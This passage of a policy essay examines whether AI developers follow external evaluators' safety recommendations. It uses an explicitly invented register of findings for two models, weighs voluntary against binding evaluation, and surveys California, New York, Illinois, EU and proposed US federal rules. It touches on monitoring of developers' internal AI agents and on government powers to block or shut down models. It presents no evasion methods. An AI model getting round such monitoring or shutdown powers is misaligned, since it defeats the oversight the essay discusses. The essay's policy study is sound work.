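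Some developers would still refuse evaluation. An American employer that turns down a consultation can still be inspected, so it gains less by refusing than a developer would if no authority could test its models. Referral also requires an authority that can act. UK AISI and CAISI could receive referrals, but neither could order a company to fix the problem.

### An invented register of 20 findings

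Suppose an evaluator tests Model A before its release and makes 20 findings, six of them urgent. The developer accepts 15 of the recommended fixes, partially accepts three and declines two. One of the three partially accepted fixes addresses an urgent finding. The evaluator wanted the developer to monitor all the work its AI agents do internally, and the developer agreed to monitor half.

Before the release, the developer reports that it has fixed 12 of the faults. The evaluator repeats its tests and confirms nine of the fixes. Over the next four months, the developer corrects the three failed fixes and completes two more. The evaluator confirms these five as well, bringing the total to 14.

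The developer then offers Model B for testing. The evaluator reruns the relevant tests and finds that four of the old faults have returned, including two urgent ones. The developer fixes three of the four before releasing the model.

| Stage | Confirmed fixed | Open | Urgent items open | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Model A | 9 | 11 | 2 | 45% |
| Just before tests of Model B | 14 | 6 | 1 | 70% |
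| After first tests of Model B | 10 | 10 | 3 | 50% |
| Release of Model B | 13 | 7 | 1 | 65% |

If the evaluator had relied on the developer's word, it would have recorded 60% at the first release instead of 45%. The register would have stayed at 70% if the evaluator had not reopened items, and Model B would probably have gone to the public with four old faults. The evaluator's tests made Model B safer than it would otherwise have been, even though the recorded figure fell from 70% to 65%.

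Seven items are still open at the end. The developer declined two and partially accepted three, and reminders are unlikely to close these five unless one side changes its mind. Of the other two, one has been open since the first evaluation and the other recurred with Model B. The urgent item still open is the dispute about monitoring, which probably matters more than the percentage.

Testing Model B would also produce new findings. The evaluator should list these separately, because adding eight new items to the original 20 would cut the rate to 46% even though the developer had kept all its earlier changes.

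### The case for keeping evaluation voluntary

Companies currently give evaluators access that few laws would require, such as access to models with some of their guardrails removed. If evaluators' advice became binding, companies might provide only what the law specified, and evaluators would find fewer faults.

Companies may also be more candid when an evaluation leads to advice rather than a penalty. When METR asked Anthropic for details about its training, Anthropic corrected what it had said earlier. A company that expected a penalty would have had reason to send such questions to its lawyers.

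Voluntary arrangements can also work faster than regulation. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent much faster than a regulator could have issued an order and heard an appeal. Voluntary arrangements can change as the technology does, whereas a legislature may take years to correct a law that specifies an outdated test.

Evaluators can also be wrong or contradict each other, as the gpt-oss reviewers did over a biology test. An order based on a faulty test could make a company work for weeks on the wrong problem. Because there are so few leading developers, a mistaken rule could affect nearly all of the most advanced models.

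Some academics see merit in the present approach. Rugaber and colleagues report that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the White House accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

The argument from speed is the least convincing of these, because a backstop power would not stop companies from fixing faults early. The risk of enforcing bad advice is more serious, but it is mainly a reason to let developers appeal and to limit what an authority can order, rather than to give it no power.

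### The case for a backstop

Organisations are least likely to follow advice when it is expensive, as the energy audits of American factories showed. For an AI company, the biggest drawback of following a recommendation may be a delay while its competitors release new models. A rule that applied to every company would reduce the disadvantage of waiting. A voluntary agreement can't do this for long if one company decides to go ahead.

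Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They called for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. AFP reports that in September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign.

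Another reason to let a regulator act before a model is released is that a fine afterwards may come too late. A regulator can fine a police force after a data breach and make it improve, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to help them make weapons.

There is still limited evidence that backstop powers improve follow-through. In Short and Toffel's study, organisations with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their commitments, which suggests that the least willing companies need more than advice. Yet the ICO's completion rate did not obviously fall when its enforcement declined. A power that the authority never uses might have little effect on an AI company with a strong reason to release a model.

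A company can want regulation and still oppose the power that would matter most to an evaluator, the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. In September, Senator Adam Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", in an article that also supported placing independent monitors inside them (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it harder to stop such a release.

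The law could make the procedure binding but leave most of the advice optional. It could require developers to allow tests, respond to each finding and report their fixes truthfully, while an authority could order changes only for a confirmed and serious danger. Developers could still disagree with most recommendations on technical grounds. They would probably be somewhat less candid, since they would dispute which dangers were serious, and the authority would need enough expertise to decide.

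### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly make developers write safety plans and disclose information. The bills before Congress in late 2026 would go much further. They differ in whether anyone would have to act on what an evaluator finds:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must anyone act on an evaluator's finding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the developer's own safety framework commits it to act |
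| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Apparently not, though a state office can make further rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Apparently only if the finding shows a breach of the Act |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Not automatically, but the European Commission can intervene after its own evaluation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
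| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | No automatic duty, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The developer would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The model would have to meet government standards |

#### State laws

California's law applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law therefore makes the promises in a developer's framework enforceable. A developer whose framework commits it to fixing every urgent finding before release would break the law by failing to do so, but developers can limit their obligations by promising less.

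SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly claimed to have fixed a dangerous flaw when it hadn't could therefore be liable. This may be the law's most useful provision for securing follow-through, since organisations in other fields commonly claim to have carried out recommendations when they haven't.

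New York's law is similar in many respects. It gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or that make false statements, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation (New York Law Journal, 2025). That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A developer that openly declined an evaluator's advice would not be liable on either ground.

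New York's legislature also originally included an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept an audit requirement in its AI safety law, which from 1 January 2028 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

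The Illinois audits will largely test whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework. The company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, and neither it nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the company hires the auditor, so the auditor may worry about keeping the contract. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, Wilson Sonsini notes, so a member of the public could not sue a company for ignoring an audit.

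#### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act gives evaluations more legal weight than any other law already in force. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must test their models and reduce serious risks. Under Articles 92 and 93, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model.

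A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to apply from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses them. A private evaluator's finding does not trigger them by itself, but a developer that ignored a well-founded warning might struggle to show that it had met its general duty to reduce the risk.

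#### Federal plans in the United States

At federal level, outside testing was still voluntary in early December. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of frontier models (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it before writing laws. While the framework remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether participating companies have to respond to the findings.

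The September accord, a public document of fewer than 400 words, requires a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports, but it has no stated mechanism for holding a company liable. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no date for the auditors to finish, so the first committee meetings may take place before there are any findings to discuss.

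*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. Under either bill, a problem found by an evaluator could affect whether the public gets the model, which would give the developer a strong reason to fix the problem first.

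The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That liability could encourage developers to follow recommendations without being ordered to, because ignoring a warning would make it harder to defend themselves in court. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

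A separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power could limit the damage from an ignored finding, but it would do little to make a company act on ordinary recommendations.

Any of these bills could change or fail. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until mid-2028, by which time developers would probably have released several more models.
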